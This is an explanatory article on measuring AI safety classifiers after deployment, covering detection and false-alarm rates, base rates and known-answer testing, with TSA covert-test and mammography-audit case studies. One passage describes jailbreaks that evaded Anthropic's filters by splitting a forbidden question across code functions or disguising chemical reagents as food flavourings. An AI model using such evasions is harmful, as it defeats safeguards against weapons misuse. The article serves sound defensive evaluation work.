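# Monitoring AI Safety Filters After Deployment: What to Measure, and What Audits of Other Screening Systems Teach

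## What screening classifiers do and how their performance is counted

A screening classifier automatically scores each item passing through a service, such as a user's request, a chatbot's reply or a social media post, and flags those that score as harmful. AI companies run classifiers around their language models to block content such as instructions for making chemical weapons. Online platforms run them on posts to find spam, nudity or terrorist propaganda. Before release, developers test a classifier on examples whose correct verdicts, called the ground truth, they already know. Once the classifier is in use, traffic changes, attackers adapt, parts of the system break, and nobody supplies the correct verdicts. Monitoring after deployment is meant to establish whether the classifier still catches what it should under these conditions, and how much it hinders people whose requests are harmless.

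A classifier runs outside the model it screens, while safety training changes the model itself. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5, for example, describes "safe-completions", a training method that aims at a safe answer instead of sorting users' intentions into allowed and refused. Companies usually use both training and classifiers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) lists refusal training, further protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity as safeguards for a single model, GPT-6 Astra. A refusal can therefore come from the model or from a filter, so a count of refusals is not necessarily a count of classifier flags.

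### Where a filter sits, and what follows a flag

An input classifier scores the user's request before the model answers, and an output classifier scores the reply, often while the model is still producing it. According to Microsoft's documentation, a filter in Azure AI Foundry, the company's cloud service for AI models, runs both the request and the reply through a set of classification models. Microsoft separately monitors for content or behaviour that suggests a customer is breaking the terms of use. This kind of review happens too late to stop a given reply, but it can detect patterns that no single message shows.

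Scoring requests and replies separately can miss harmful exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes attackers who scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, so that the request looked like ordinary code. Others had the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so that the reply looked harmless to anyone who had not read the request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the request that prompted it.

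Whatever its position, the classifier produces a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which an item counts as flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. A classifier that flags everything catches every harmful item but is useless. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold, and engineers often plot the two against each other across all thresholds, in a graph called an ROC curve. They also commonly set the false alarm rate first. In several of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how well each classifier withstood attack. Microsoft grades text in four categories of harm as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and lets customers of certain models adjust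 the settings for requests and replies separately, so the same classifier's detection rate varies with each customer's settings.

The simplest response to a flag is to block. If the classifier scores a reply as the model writes it, one flag cuts off the rest of the reply. A milder response is fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. A flag can also trigger further review. In Anthropic's latest design, a classifier that uses very little compute scores all traffic from the model's internal activations and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. A combined score then determines the outcome. In a month of shadow deployment, a trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. OpenAI's version, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, starts with a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation concerns biology. Because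 a flag at that stage identifies the topic and not whether the conversation is harmful, a published flag rate is hard to interpret unless the company states which stage it counted.

On social media, people have usually done the closer review. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report from New York University's business school, describes the process at Facebook. Software or a user flagged a post, a moderator removed it or left it up, and the person affected could appeal.

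### The two-by-two table

Every item is either harmful or harmless, and the classifier either flags it or does not. The basic accuracy measures come from counting these four combinations. For example, a hypothetical service might handle 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and use a classifier that flags 95% of the harmful conversations and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
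| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 95 (catches) | 50,000 (false alarms) | 50,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 (misses) | 9,949,900 | 9,949,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The measures differ in which cell goes on top of the fraction and which total goes underneath.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | Share of all incoming items that are harmful | 100 / 10,000,000 = 0.001% |
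| Detection rate (also recall or sensitivity) | Share of harmful items that the classifier flags | 95 / 100 = 95% |
| False alarm rate (also false positive rate) | Share of harmless items that the classifier flags | 50,000 / 9,999,900 = 0.5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are in fact harmful | 95 / 50,095 = 0.19% |
| Flag rate | Share of all items flagged, rightly or wrongly | 50,095 / 10,000,000 = 0.5% |
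| Residual prevalence | Share of what gets past the filter that is still harmful | 5 / 9,949,905 = 0.00005% |

When harm is this rare, nearly everything the classifier flags is harmless, so the flag rate nearly equals the false alarm rate. Any operator can therefore estimate the false alarm rate from the flag rate in its logs, without judging any conversations.

A filter's false alarm rate depends on whether it is counted per message or per conversation. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag about 4.9% of harmless ten-message conversations at least once. Two companies that report the same percentage may therefore give their users quite different experiences if one counts messages and the other counts conversations.

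Three further measures describe the system around the classifier. Throughput is how many items the whole system, including human reviewers, can handle in a given time and at what cost. Computing is part of that cost, which is why a cheap classifier is used to select the conversations that an expensive one scores.

Availability is the share of time the classifier is running and able to act. At 99.9% availability, it is out of action for about 86 seconds a day, which in the example affects about 10,000 conversations if traffic is even. The system lets all of these through unscreened if it fails open, and blocks them all if it fails closed. Users may not see such failures. Microsoft advises developers to check that the filter's result contains no error object, which implies that a reply can arrive without being properly checked.

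Coverage is the share of traffic, across all routes into the system, that passes through the classifier. Microsoft's filter, for example, does not apply to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. A harmful item on an unscreened route counts as a miss, however well the classifier performs elsewhere. Coverage is separate from detection quality, which can differ across the traffic the classifier does screen. Microsoft trained and tested its main text filters on eight languages, and warns that they work in many others but that quality might vary.

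### Why most flags are false

The precision figure in the table means that only one of every 527 conversations the classifier flags is harmful, even though it catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags only one in 200 harmless ones. Precision is this low because of the base rate. Harmful conversations are so rare that 0.5% of the harmless conversations is far more than 95% of the harmful ones.

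*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the standard statement of this point in computer security. Intrusion detection systems monitor a computer network for signs of a break-in. Axelsson began with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is correct for 99% of people who have the disease and 99% of people who don't. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease. People tend to ignore the disease's rarity when they estimate this chance intuitively, and this error is called the base-rate fallacy.

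In symbols, write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate. Bayes' theorem gives

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

When b is very small, (1 − b) is almost 1, and the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is also very small. Axelsson applied this to a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them real attacks. If the detector catches both and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, it produces two true alarms and about one false one, a precision of about 66%. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision drops only to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, precision falls to around 2% even with perfect detection. Axelsson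 concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the ability to recognise attacks, limits what such a system can do.

The same is true in the chatbot example. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% catches five more harmful conversations but leaves precision at 0.2%. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.05%, raises precision to 1.9%. For half of all flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless conversations.

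The number of flags determines how many reviewers are needed. Barrett reported that Facebook's users and software together flagged more than three million items a day and that 15,000 people reviewed them, which works out at 200 items per reviewer per day. At that pace, reading all 50,095 flags in a day would take about 250 reviewers, who together would find 95 harmful conversations. The 200 is a crude average over the whole workforce. One former moderator in Dublin told Barrett he was expected to handle 600 to 800 items in a shift, at 30 to 60 seconds each, though Facebook said its contractors did not enforce quotas. At the Dublin pace, 63 to 84 reviewers would be enough, but a long chatbot conversation may well take more than a minute to judge.

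Reviewers also make more mistakes when they work quickly. Barrett cites Mark Zuckerberg's admission in 2018 that Facebook's moderators made the wrong call in more than one case out of ten. If reviewers in the example wrongly judged even a tenth of the 50,000 harmless conversations to be harmful, they would report about 5,000 of them, along with about 85 that really were harmful. The base-rate problem therefore affects human review too, and the company would estimate its classifier's precision at around 10% when it is actually 0.2%.

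How far Axelsson's conclusion applies to AI filters depends on who, if anyone, has to respond to the alarms. The arithmetic holds for any detector. The base rates were assumptions, as Axelsson said, and so was the claim that people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. Research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggested this, but nobody had tested it in computer security. When an AI filter blocks automatically, no security officer has to review its alarms. Its false alarms instead affect 50,000 users a day who asked something harmless. A company might reasonably accept more than 500 needless refusals for each set of weapons instructions it stops, but it would be absurd to accept that many for each swear word. The formula can be used to calculate this ratio, but not to decide what ratio is acceptable.

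Later intrusion-detection researchers took low precision as given and studied how to handle it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before responding to signals, since acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them makes the detector pointless. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Erbacher and co-authors argued that researchers should study false alarms as closely as correct detections.

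Passing flagged items to another classifier addresses the problem more directly, because it changes the base rate. Among the 50,095 flagged conversations, one in 527 is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 in the raw traffic. If another classifier had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the earlier ones, it would keep about 90 of the harmful conversations and only 250 of the harmless ones. Precision would rise to roughly 26%, but five of the harmful conversations already flagged would be missed. The assumption of independence is weak, since two classifiers that learned from similar data tend to misclassify the same items. On a set of recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two separate language-model classifiers agreed more closely with each other than either did with the scores of a classifier built on the guarded model's internal activations.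 This supports combining different kinds of classifier.

### Why misses are the hardest thing to count

Reviewers normally read only what the classifier or a user has flagged. "We review content once it is reported to us," Zuckerberg wrote of Facebook in 2017. This fills in the top row of the two-by-two table and leaves the bottom row blank. A company can calculate its precision from the top row alone. If it also knows the total traffic, it can calculate its flag rate and closely approximate its false alarm rate, because nearly all conversations are harmless. It can't calculate its detection rate from these figures, because that requires the total number of harmful conversations, including the ones nobody flagged.

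A falling detection rate also doesn't show up reliably in the figures a company does have. If detection in the example fell from 95% to 50%, the daily number of flags would fall only from 50,095 to 50,050. A count of that size varies by a couple of hundred from day to day by chance alone, so the drop would not be noticeable. If reviewers read every flag and never erred, they would see confirmed catches fall from 95 to 50. But they would see about the same drop if the classifier were working as well as before and only half as many people had tried to misuse the service that day.

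The bottom row can also be falsely reassuring. In the example, an unflagged conversation has a 99.99995% probability of being harmless, but with the classifier switched off, the figure would still be 99.999%. Axelsson noticed this too, and called it the base-rate fallacy in reverse. When attacks are rare, traffic that raises no alert is nearly always safe, whatever the detection rate. A statement that practically all unflagged traffic is clean is therefore true, but it gives almost no information about how well the classifier works.

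Only five of the 9.95 million conversations are misses, so an auditor sampling at random would have to read about two million to expect to find one. At 200 conversations a day, auditing a single day's traffic this way would take about 10,000 working days, with about a one-in-three chance of finding no misses.

### Known-answer tests, random samples and the rule of three

Operators have two ways to learn about the bottom row. They can submit harmful items of their own and count how many the classifier flags, or they can read a sample of the traffic it passed.

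In a known-answer test, the tester sends an item through the live system already knowing the correct verdict. The tester doesn't have to search for rare events, because the test supplies them. If the test items enter by the same routes as customers' requests, they also check more than the classifier, because a filter that has crashed or was never connected on one route will produce a string of misses.

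The number of tests limits what a result with no failures can prove. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the usual rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability at about 3/n, for n above 30. The rule comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons who were reporting series of operations without complications that the risk was still not zero. It took the rule from Hanley's 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

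If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × p ≈ 3 for small p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no misses, the upper limit is therefore about 5% after 60 tests, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. The rule applies only when there are no misses. A classifier that detects 95% of harm would pass 60 tests without a miss less than one time in twenty, so a tester should expect some misses and will then need an ordinary confidence interval.

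The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what the classifier will face in use. Three hundred rewordings of one jailbreak (an input written to get a harmful answer past a model's safeguards) are closer to one test than to 300. And a test set can only contain attacks that somebody has thought of. Axelsson recounts that in a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems. False alarms did not rise to match, and Axelsson conjectured that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the background traffic. Similarly, a classifier that does well on last year's jailbreaks may do badly on this month's, and testing it on old harmless traffic can make its false alarm rate look better than it is.

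Sampling the unflagged traffic draws on what users actually sent, so it does not depend on anyone's imagination. The low base rate is again a problem, because even a large sample may contain no harmful conversations. Suppose reviewers read 300,000 unflagged conversations, which would take 1,500 working days at the pace above, and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to one unflagged conversation in 100,000 could still be harmful, or about 100 a day. Since the classifier catches 95 a day, its detection rate could be just under half. A plain random sample of this size, even if reviewers find nothing harmful in it, therefore could not distinguish a classifier that catches 95% of harmful conversations from one that catches 50%. Stratified sampling, which draws more heavily from the traffic where misses are more likely, reduces the number of conversations reviewers need to read.

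## Airport checkpoints: covert tests with simulated weapons

Real bombs are so rare at airport checkpoints that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) relies on known-answer tests, in which undercover testers try to get guns and fake bombs past its officers. Most of the detection rates are secret, but government auditors have published a good deal about how the tests work and where they go wrong.

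### How a covert test works

The fullest public account of these tests is *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. Planners at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) first write a scenario that specifies the threat item, where the tester will hide it and which route it will take. Testers then pose as passengers and carry the item on their bodies, in a carry-on bag or in checked luggage.

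At the checkpoint, the item has to get past several layers of screening. An officer checks the passenger's documents, the passenger walks through a metal detector or body scanner, and another officer examines X-ray images of the bag. When a machine raises an alarm, officers have to resolve it, for instance with a pat-down or a swab for traces of explosive. TSA counts a detection only if its staff recognise the item and keep it out of the departure area, so a correct alarm that an officer dismisses counts as a miss.

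Before testing starts, the managers tell local police and the federal security director, TSA's senior official at the airport. The screening officers on duty are not supposed to know. Afterwards the testers go over the result with those officers, and by law an officer who fails may not return to the task tested without remedial training.

Three offices run these tests. TSA's Inspection office tests the whole system, including machines and procedures, while its Security Operations office tests only whether officers follow the procedures. The Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, sends auditors from outside TSA.

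A test of the whole system can reveal a failure without showing which part caused it. In *Transportation Security* (2008), GAO listed three possible causes: the machine doesn't react to the item, the officer doesn't follow the procedure, or the procedure is too vague to lead the officer to the item. TSA's inspectors were not systematically recording which of these caused each failure. They said that failures often had several causes, and that when a machine didn't raise an alarm, the fake bomb might have been badly made and the machine might have been working correctly. A badly made test item is a problem for any known-answer test, because the tester knows the correct verdict only if the item resembles the threat.

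Security Operations later required its testers to assign one of three root causes to every failure: the officer didn't know the procedure, performed it badly or didn't think it important. Testers told GAO that they picked one of these by default after ruling out the other two, so the records looked more informative than they were.

### Three detections in 70 tests

In June 2015, ABC News reported that airport screeners had failed 67 of 70 undercover tests by the Inspector General, citing officials briefed on the results (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, 2015). In one test, a man set off a metal detector, and the officer who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. *Red Team agents use disguises, ingenuity to expose TSA vulnerabilities* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) gave the same count, citing an unnamed law enforcement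 official, and two senators repeated it in a public statement.

Three detections in 70 tests is a detection rate of 4.3%. Since the count isn't zero, the rule of three doesn't apply. The upper limit of the exact 95% interval is the detection rate p at which three or fewer detections would occur only 2.5% of the time:

Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(70, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁷⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025.

The solution is about 12.0%. The lower limit, at which three or more detections would occur 2.5% of the time, is about 0.9%.

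Seventy tests were therefore enough to show that the checkpoints did very badly against these items, but would have been much less useful for showing good performance. If officers had caught 67 of the 70 items, the interval would run from 88% to 99.1%, so they could be missing anywhere from about one item in eight to fewer than one in a hundred.

The calculation assumes that the tests were independent. In *TSA*, his written testimony to a House committee in November 2015, Inspector General John Roth said that his auditors had run multiple tests at each of eight airports. Tests at the same airport share officers, managers and machines, so they aren't fully independent. But Roth also said that the results were consistent across every airport, so it is unlikely that one or two bad airports account for the figure.

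Roth and TSA disagreed about what the tests had measured. At the hearing, the agency's new head, Peter Neffenger, said the tests had focused on one element, the body scanner, and that the system as a whole remained effective (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *TSA*, 2017). Roth said the tests had covered the whole checkpoint under real conditions. The audit's stated subject was the scanner, the software that marks suspicious spots on its images, and the officers who follow up the alarms, so it covered more than one machine but not all of aviation security.

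Neffenger's account of the causes is a good reason to test scanners and officers together. He said that the scanners performed to standard when staff used them properly, but that officers didn't fully understand them, had inadequate procedures for resolving alarms and were under pressure to clear passengers quickly. GAO had earlier found that TSA judged how well the scanners worked overall without accounting for their operators. If, hypothetically, a scanner alarmed on 90% of threats and officers wrongly dismissed half of those alarms, the checkpoint would stop 45% of threats. An AI company whose classifier sends flags to human reviewers could make the same mistake if it published only the classifier's detection rate.

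### Did the testers know too much?

In 2013, after an investigator got a fake bomb through Newark airport, John Pistole, then head of TSA, told Congress that the agency's red team, staff who play the attacker, were "super terrorists". He said they knew the equipment and procedures exactly and could conceal things in ways that "not even the best terrorists would be able to". The Washington Times (2015) reported that Homeland Security officials made a similar argument about the 2015 tests, implying that the testers were trained to get round security.

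Roth contradicted them before a Senate committee on 9 June 2015, saying that his testers were auditors with no specialised background or training in this kind of work. The Los Angeles Times, which had described the testers as an elite red team, printed a correction.

Roth's answer resolves the objection for the 2015 tests, but not for the tests Pistole was talking about. Tests by experts measure how well a checkpoint stops the best-informed attackers, and may understate how often it stops ordinary ones. If auditors without training got 67 of 70 items through, experts would presumably have done at least as well. But a high detection rate against untrained auditors would be weak evidence that a checkpoint could stop an expert. Similarly, an AI filter that blocks plainly worded requests may still fail against a practised writer of jailbreaks.

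### What is secret, and the retest of 2017

TSA classifies the validated results of the Inspector General's tests as Secret, along with any comparisons or trends drawn from them and the specific weaknesses found. It keeps the details of its screening procedures at a lower level of secrecy. The public can learn how many airports the auditors visited, what broad kinds of failure they found, how many recommendations they made, and how many of those TSA has carried out.

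The results are kept secret for good reason, since a list of what gets through would help anyone planning an attack. But this leaves outsiders with a handful of leaks and no official series of detection rates. At the November 2015 hearing, Representative John Mica cited a 2007 press report that put the failure rate at 75%, and then the 95% rate from 2015.

The next leak concerned tests that the Inspector General ran at 20 airports and reported in September 2017. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quoted a single unnamed source familiar with the classified report, who said that screening had failed more than half the time. When ABC asked whether the rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." The 80% figure therefore came from ABC's question, and the source only loosely agreed to it. Other outlets, including International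 Airport Review in *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*, repeated the figure, citing ABC, without independent confirmation.

The same source said that the result was better than in 2015. A failure rate of 80% would mean that officers caught 20%, which is above the 12% upper limit for the earlier tests. But nobody has published the number of tests behind the 2017 figure, and the audits differed in scope. The earlier one centred on the body scanner, and the later one covered checkpoint equipment and officers more generally. The evidence supports saying that most items got through both times, but it isn't enough to establish a trend.

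### Why airports got better results when they tested themselves

The best evidence for using independent testers comes from TSA's programme. Until 2015, staff at each airport tested their own colleagues. TSA then hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and the officers did worse. TSA concluded that its earlier results had probably made screening look better than it was. *How Not to Red Team*, Zenko's 2016 post for the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes GAO's finding that seven of ten airports struggled to find testers whom the officers would not recognise. One smaller airport resorted to new hires, members of the National Guard and FBI staff.

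TSA redesigned the programme in 2016. Airport teams kept testing, but headquarters sent its own teams to repeat some of the scenarios and compare detection rates. A large gap would suggest a problem with the airport's tests. GAO analysed about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. At checkpoints, the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates than the airport teams in all three half-year periods, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit each time. The size of the gap is secret. For checked baggage, the gap stayed within the limit. This may be partly because officers screening checked bags don't see the owners.

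GAO's auditors also watched 26 tests at five airports and learned why some tests weren't secret. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, an officer said colleagues often recognized a test because the testers always used the same bag. Officers passed all three of the airport-run tests that GAO watched, but failed many of the 19 run by headquarters.

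These observations don't prove that tip-offs caused the whole gap. About 80 airport teams built their own fake bombs, partly from items they bought locally, and some may have been easier to spot than others. The headquarters testers were TSA officers on assignment from other airports, so they weren't strictly outsiders. Still, the contractor's and headquarters' results both differed from the airports' in the same direction, and TSA used the airports' results as the performance measure it reported every quarter to the White House budget office.

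According to the recommendation updates on the web page for GAO's *Aviation Security*, TSA's review eventually found both the headquarters and the airport test results unreliable for national analysis. TSA stopped using headquarters tests as a check in December 2018 and introduced a new programme, Index Testing, in March 2020.

Inspection, the other TSA office, had by then developed a stricter method. Its staff choose airports at random, excluding any they have visited recently. They tell the security director only immediately before starting, test several checkpoints at once and leave after one round, because news of a test spreads. Specialists at headquarters build all the threat items and hide them the same way each time. Before testing, the office decides which results it will exclude, such as those from officers who have already faced the same item. It reports a confidence interval with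 each detection rate. One scenario involved 280 tests, enough to estimate a detection rate near 50% to within about six percentage points.

The engineers who maintain a classifier can tune it to test prompts they have already seen, so a fixed set of prompts has much the same weakness as the familiar bag, even though a classifier can't recognise a tester's face. The airport precautions carry over fairly directly. People outside the classifier team should write the tests, keep them from that team, replace them often and send them without warning.

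Covert tests also need to cover the right routes. TSA's risk assessment for 2016 contained 20 attack scenarios that used the expedited lanes, where approved passengers keep their shoes on and leave laptops in their bags. The next year, Security Operations tested 30 scenarios, and one used such a lane. Its managers had chosen the scenarios mainly by their own judgement of which procedures officers tended to get wrong. A detection rate based on those tests is very weak evidence of how well screening works in the expedited lanes.

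### Machines that TSA could not check

Equipment needs its own checks, even when people are independently tested. *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations* (Bumgardner, June 2019), a review for Congress by a senior official in the Inspector General's office, covers four rounds of covert testing, all of which found weaknesses. The first, in 2014, concerned the machines that scan checked baggage for explosives. TSA had no process for finding out why a machine had failed a test, and it could not independently determine whether the machines in use at airports were operating at the correct detection standard.

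By the time Bumgardner testified, TSA had carried out four of the five recommendations from that audit, so the finding describes 2014 and may not describe 2019. It is still serious, because TSA had spent $540 million on checked-baggage equipment and $11 million on training since 2009, and the auditors found no improvement over that period. A machine may meet its standard at purchase and fall below it later, and a buyer that can't measure this has to take the supplier's word. A company that rents an AI filter from a cloud provider is in a similar position unless it tests the filter with its own items.

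### Fictitious threats on the X-ray screen

Covert tests need a tester, a disguise and a fake bomb, so any one officer faces few of them. Threat image projection takes far fewer resources. According to FEDweek, the software adds fictional guns or explosives to X-ray images of real bags during an officer's ordinary work, and the officer has to decide whether the bag contains a threat. TSA can repeat this throughout the year to calculate a detection rate for each officer, and some airports use the results to plan individual training.

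This is a continuous known-answer test, but of only one step. The software adds the threat to an image that the machine has already made, so it doesn't test whether the machine would have shown a real bomb clearly. It also doesn't test the body scanner, the pat-down or the bag search. And because projections make threats more common on the screen than in luggage, officers may be more alert than they would be if they saw nothing suspicious for months. An AI company could similarly mix conversations with known verdicts into its human reviewers' queue. That would measure how well the reviewers judge conversations, but not how many harmful ones never reach the queue.

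The method also depends on collecting the results. HSToday quotes GAO's finding that airports' reporting of these results was incomplete in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014, because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading. GAO recommended that airports enter results by hand where they couldn't upload them, and it lists the recommendation as implemented.

### Slow repairs

In 2015, TSA set up a process to make sure the weaknesses its tests found were fixed. Inspection submitted nine weaknesses to it, three of them directly about checkpoints or checked baggage. GAO found that by September 2018 TSA had closed only one, after two years, because the office concerned had changed its policy. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years, and three of those had gone four, five and seven months without anyone in charge. The process had no deadlines and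 no procedure for escalating stalled cases. TSA accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, which included setting deadlines, choosing test scenarios by risk and improving the airports' tests.

The Inspector General's figures are similar. By June 2019, TSA had completed one of the eight recommendations from the 2017 checkpoint tests, according to Bumgardner.

Some fixes went faster, mostly changes to training and procedure. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2020) reports that TSA reviewed 62 risks between May 2015 and June 2019, drawn from covert tests and reports of new threats. TSA changed its training in response to 56 of them. Test data also showed that officers kept missing certain kinds of objects in crowded X-ray images. From January 2016, TSA tried having passengers take larger electronics out of their bags, along with more targeted searches, and detection improved. The new procedure was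 in force nationwide by September 2018. The audits don't show how much changes like these raised detection overall, because the relevant results are secret.

### Detection and queues

Every covert tester carries a simulated weapon, so covert tests measure the detection rate but not false alarms or throughput. A checkpoint could score well by searching every passenger by hand, even if this caused long queues.

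TSA gives passengers it considers high-risk a pat-down and a closer search of their belongings. TSA's Security Operations left tests of this enhanced screening out of its comparisons because officers tend to find more threat items when they search more thoroughly. But searching everyone this way would take much more time. Bumgardner put the number of passengers at about two million a day, so even ten extra seconds each would add more than 5,500 hours of screening daily.

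Before 2015, TSA was under pressure to screen passengers quickly. It had greatly expanded expedited screening, and under a practice called managed inclusion it sent some ordinary passengers through the expedited lanes without assessing their risk. After the leak, the agency retrained its officers, ended one form of managed inclusion and dropped some of the rules that had let whole categories of passengers through with lighter checks. Zenko attributes the longer lines of early 2016 to these changes. He gives no waiting times, and the changes were probably not the only cause. At the 2015 hearing, Representative Elijah Cummings had already complained that airlines' fees for checked bags were greatly increasing the amount of carry-on luggage.

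In June 2016, a Senate committee held a hearing on the problem, and Roth (2016) again presented his office's covert tests in his testimony, *Frustrated Travelers*. Kerley and Cook, who reported the poor 2017 results, also reported that TSA had changed its procedures to shorten the lines. Outsiders cannot tell whether shortening the lines reduced detection, because TSA does not publish detection rates from before and after the change.

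## Breast cancer screening: audits that follow patients after a negative result

Breast cancer screening programmes can count many of their misses by following up the women they cleared, because a missed cancer keeps growing and a doctor will often diagnose it within a year or two. Airport auditors have to carry simulated weapons because a real one that gets through usually leaves no trace.

Screening mammography is a breast X-ray for women who have no symptoms. A radiologist reads the images and either clears the woman until her next screen or calls her back for more imaging. If the new images still look suspicious, a doctor takes a tissue sample, which settles whether she has cancer. A callback only flags a possible cancer, and most women who are called back don't have it.

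### What a practice counts, and what the law requires

A routine audit uses four figures. The callback rate is the share of screening examinations that lead to a callback, and it corresponds to a classifier's flag rate. The share of callbacks that prove to be cancer is the radiologists' precision. The number of cancers found per 1,000 examinations depends on how common cancer is among the patients as well as on how well radiologists read. The fourth figure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one. These cancers are the audit's evidence of misses.

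American facilities must calculate the first three. The eCFR's *Quality standards*, the current text of the federal regulation under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, requires every facility to follow up its positive mammograms and compare the tissue results with the radiologist's report. The facility must calculate the figures at least once every 12 months, for each radiologist and for all of them together. A designated radiologist reviews the results, informs the others and documents any action taken. The first audit may take a further 12 months to complete, because diagnoses take time to arrive. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised the regulations in 2023, partly to strengthen this audit and give radiologists better feedback.

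Facilities have a weaker duty to follow up missed cancers. A facility must review a patient's earlier mammograms if it learns that she later developed breast cancer, but the audit rules don't require it to search for such patients. If she moves away or goes to another hospital, it may never learn of the cancer. The rules also set no minimum for any of the three figures. Inspectors visit every year and, according to the National Academies, check that each facility has a system for recording the audit data. A facility can therefore meet the audit requirement without knowing what share of cancers it detects.

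### How a cancer registry supplies the misses

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a research network funded by the US National Cancer Institute, can find cancers diagnosed after a negative mammogram. Participating facilities record the radiologist's initial verdict on each screen, and researchers match the women's records with diagnoses in state cancer registries. *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Diagnostic Digital Mammography* describes this matching for the Consortium's companion study. Because a registry collects diagnoses from many hospitals, it can include women who never returned to the facility that screened them.

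The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams* counts an examination as a cancer if a tissue diagnosis of cancer follows within a year, and as a non-cancer otherwise. A cancer counts as caught if the radiologist's initial assessment was abnormal, and as missed if it was negative.

Lehman, Arao and colleagues (2017), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography*, applied this method to 1,682,504 examinations of 792,808 women between 2007 and 2013. The 359 radiologists, at 95 facilities, called women back after 11.6% of examinations. They found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations and missed 0.8. The following table scales these averages to 10,000 examinations, with small rounding errors.

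| | Cancer within a year | No cancer within a year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Called back | 51 | 1,109 | 1,160 |
| Cleared | 8 | 8,832 | 8,840 |
| Total | 59 | 9,941 | 10,000 |

A facility needs the registry to identify the eight cancers among the 8,840 women it cleared. It can then calculate its detection rate by dividing the 51 cancers it caught by all 59. Lehman and colleagues report a detection rate of 86.9% from the unrounded data, with a 95% confidence interval of 86.3% to 87.6%. Radiologists correctly cleared 88.9% of women without cancer (the specificity), so the false alarm rate was 11.1%. Only 4.4% of callbacks proved to be cancer. AI companies have no comparable registry of harm that followed unflagged conversations.

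The registry shows that a cancer appeared, but not whether a radiologist could have seen it at the time of screening. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant et al., 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 119 women with interval cancers in a Swiss programme. They found no visible sign of cancer in 82 cases (69%) and classified the other 37 as potentially missed. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind et al., 2021) sorted 429 Swedish cases into true negatives, minimal signs and false negatives. Such reviews are uncertain. Estimates of the miss rate range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knows that the woman later developed cancer.

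The one-year limit also excludes some misses. If a radiologist overlooks a slow-growing tumour and another finds it at a screen two years later, the first examination counts as a correct negative. The initial reading flagged 86.9% of the cancers diagnosed within a year, but the share of visible cancers that radiologists noticed may be higher or lower.

### Why callback and detection belong together

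When a practice's callback rate falls from 12% to 8%, its radiologists may have become better at recognising harmless shadows, or they may have become less willing to flag doubtful images. The callback rate alone doesn't show which happened. If the patients are similar and the detection rate has held steady, the practice has improved. If the detection rate has also fallen, the practice may be raising fewer false alarms but missing more cancers.

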